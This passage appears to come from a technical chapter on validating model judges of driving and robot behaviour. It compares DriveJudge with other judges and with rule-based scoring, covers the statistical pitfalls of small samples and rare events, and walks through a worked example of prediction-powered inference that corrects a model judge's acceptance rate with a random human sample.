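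To create training examples, Sun and colleagues assumed that a rule did not apply if it gave a low score to driving that annotators had called reasonable. They found that even when they used the annotators' answers to switch rules on and off, the resulting scores matched those answers in at most 93.8% of cases. The remaining cases presumably include bad driving that none of the seven rules covers.

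The table compares DriveJudge with other judges on the test set. Each judge gives a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.7 counts as "reasonable". The last column shows AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "reasonable" | 76.7% | 50.0% |
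| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| EPDMS, all rules | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| DriveJudge-8B | 80.9% | 78.9% |

A judge that never looked at the video would match GPT-5.4's seemingly respectable accuracy, as the first row shows. GPT-5.4's AUC shows that its scores did not separate good driving from bad at all. Anyone who reports a model judge's accuracy should therefore include this baseline.

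DriveJudge clearly does better than chance, but it still misorders about one in five pairs of clips. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, its accuracy rises to 84.0%, and it makes about 31% fewer errors than always answering "reasonable" would.

The comparison puts EPDMS at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues picked moments when human drivers scored badly on its rules, and many of these are likely false alarms. The gap might be much smaller on ordinary driving. DriveJudge also had an advantage over GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 because it was trained on the annotators' answers. A small vision-language model trained on the same answers to give a score directly, without the rules, had an AUC of 68.7%. A DriveJudge model of the same size reached 78.0%, so the rules seem to help.

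In a second test, each judge chose the better of two trajectories. The test drew on the 1,166 pairs in the validation set of an earlier project, DriveCritic. Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs in which they saw no clear preference, and DriveJudge-8B chose correctly in 82.8% of the remaining 862. If it had been right on half of the removed pairs, its accuracy on the full set would have been 74%. The labels were not fully independent human judgements, because GPT-4 proposed them and people then verified them. People may accept a proposed label that they would not have chosen themselves.

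Sun and colleagues used DriveJudge to rescore eight existing driving programs. All eight scores rose, by 0.057 to 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only two neighbouring programs swapped places in the ranking. They take the higher scores as a sign that rule-based scoring underrates modern programs. That may be true, but any judge trained to accept some rule violations would raise the scores, whether or not those violations were justified. The choice between EPDMS and DriveJudge hardly affects how these programs rank, but it does affect estimates of how much of their driving is acceptable considerably.

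### Why agreement on clear cases may not carry over

Automatic checks can match people far more closely than DriveJudge does. In the robot-arm benchmark *SafeStage*, reviewers labelled 240 runs. They confirmed 95.8% of the violations that the benchmark's checks reported (precision), and the checks caught 98.8% of the violations that reviewers found (recall).

However, *SafeStage* uses programs instead of a model judge. They read the exact position, speed and contacts of every object from the simulator. For example, they count a contact only if its force exceeds 0.1 newtons and it lasts for several frames. A robot on a real pavement has to estimate all of this from its sensors.

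The cases are also easier to judge. The researchers built each of the 97 tasks around one known hazard, with at least one safe way to reach the goal and one unsafe way. People can easily agree on whether a bottle fell off a coffee can. Two careful people could disagree about many of DriveJudge's clips of real driving, and when they do, a judge can't agree with both.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If half of the 240 runs contained a violation, the reported precision and recall would imply that the checks wrongly flag 4.3% of safe runs. With the same error rates but violations in only 5% of runs, precision would fall to 55%.

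Small samples make such checks look more conclusive than they are. If a judge matches people on 48 of 50 clips, its agreement is 96%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 87% to 99%. If 95% of clips are acceptable, a judge that always answered "acceptable" would match people on about 47 or 48 of the 50. The operator should therefore check a judge on real recordings from the robot's own streets, include enough disputed segments, and report its errors on good and bad segments separately.

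### Correcting a model with a human sample

A model judge doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, as long as the operator measures its average error. A method called prediction-powered inference does this with a random sample of human labels. The analyst averages the model's labels over the whole set, then adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample:

estimate = average model label (whole set) + average of (human label − model label) (sample)

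Suppose the operator records 10,000 segments with new software, and a model judge accepts 96% of them. The operator draws 500 of these segments at random, gives them to the three raters, and uses the raters' majority verdict as the human label.

| | Raters accept | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 455 | 20 | 475 |
| Model rejects | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 460 | 40 | 500 |

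In the sample, the raters accept 92% and the model accepts 95%, so the average difference is −3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 96 − 3 = 93%.

The model accepted 95% of the sample, compared with 96% of the whole set, which suggests that the random sample happened to include a slightly higher share of unacceptable segments. The correction accounts for this, whereas the raters' 92% alone would not. It also narrows the margin of error from ±2.4 points for the human labels alone to ±2.0 points, if segments are independent. Without the model, the operator would need about 700 human labels to get the same precision.

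The gain is modest, even though the judge agrees with the raters on 95% of the sample, because it misses half of the 40 segments they reject. A perfect judge would reduce the margin to ±0.5 points. A judge that accepted everything would leave both the raters' estimate of 92% and its margin unchanged. One that rejected 8% of segments at random would widen the margin to ±3.4 points. The analyst can limit this damage by multiplying the model's labels by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, so that a poor judge has less influence.

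The correction fails if the sample isn't random. Suppose the operator saved time by showing the raters only segments that the model had rejected. In the table, the raters accept 5 of those 25, so their ratings average 20 points higher than the model's, and the corrected estimate would be an impossible 116%. A less extreme selection, such as daytime segments only, would give a wrong answer that looks plausible. If the operator deliberately sampled some kinds of segment more heavily, the weights described in the previous chapter can correct the estimate.

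It also fails if conditions change after the raters have finished. The 3 points measure this judge's error on this software and these streets. A new version might make the robot move in ways that the judge misreads more often, so each version needs its own human sample. The judge also must not have trained on the sampled labels. If it has memorised the raters' answers, it will match them almost perfectly in the sample, and the measured difference will be close to zero even if the judge does badly on everything else. Raters who see the judge's label before they answer cause a similar problem.

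The method also does not remove the raters' own errors. It estimates how the raters would have judged all 10,000 segments, so if a parked van hides a hazard from all three of them, the corrected figure still counts that segment as acceptable. The margins of error must also allow for clustering if the 500 segments come from a smaller number of whole trajectories.

Rare, serious events are the hardest case. If one segment in 500 contains a life-threatening near miss, a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none. The sample then can't show whether the model missed any, and the usual margin of error would be meaningless. The operator can look for such events by having people watch the segments that the model scores lowest and those where the robot's log shows hard braking. This can find near misses, but it can't show how many remain in the segments nobody watched.
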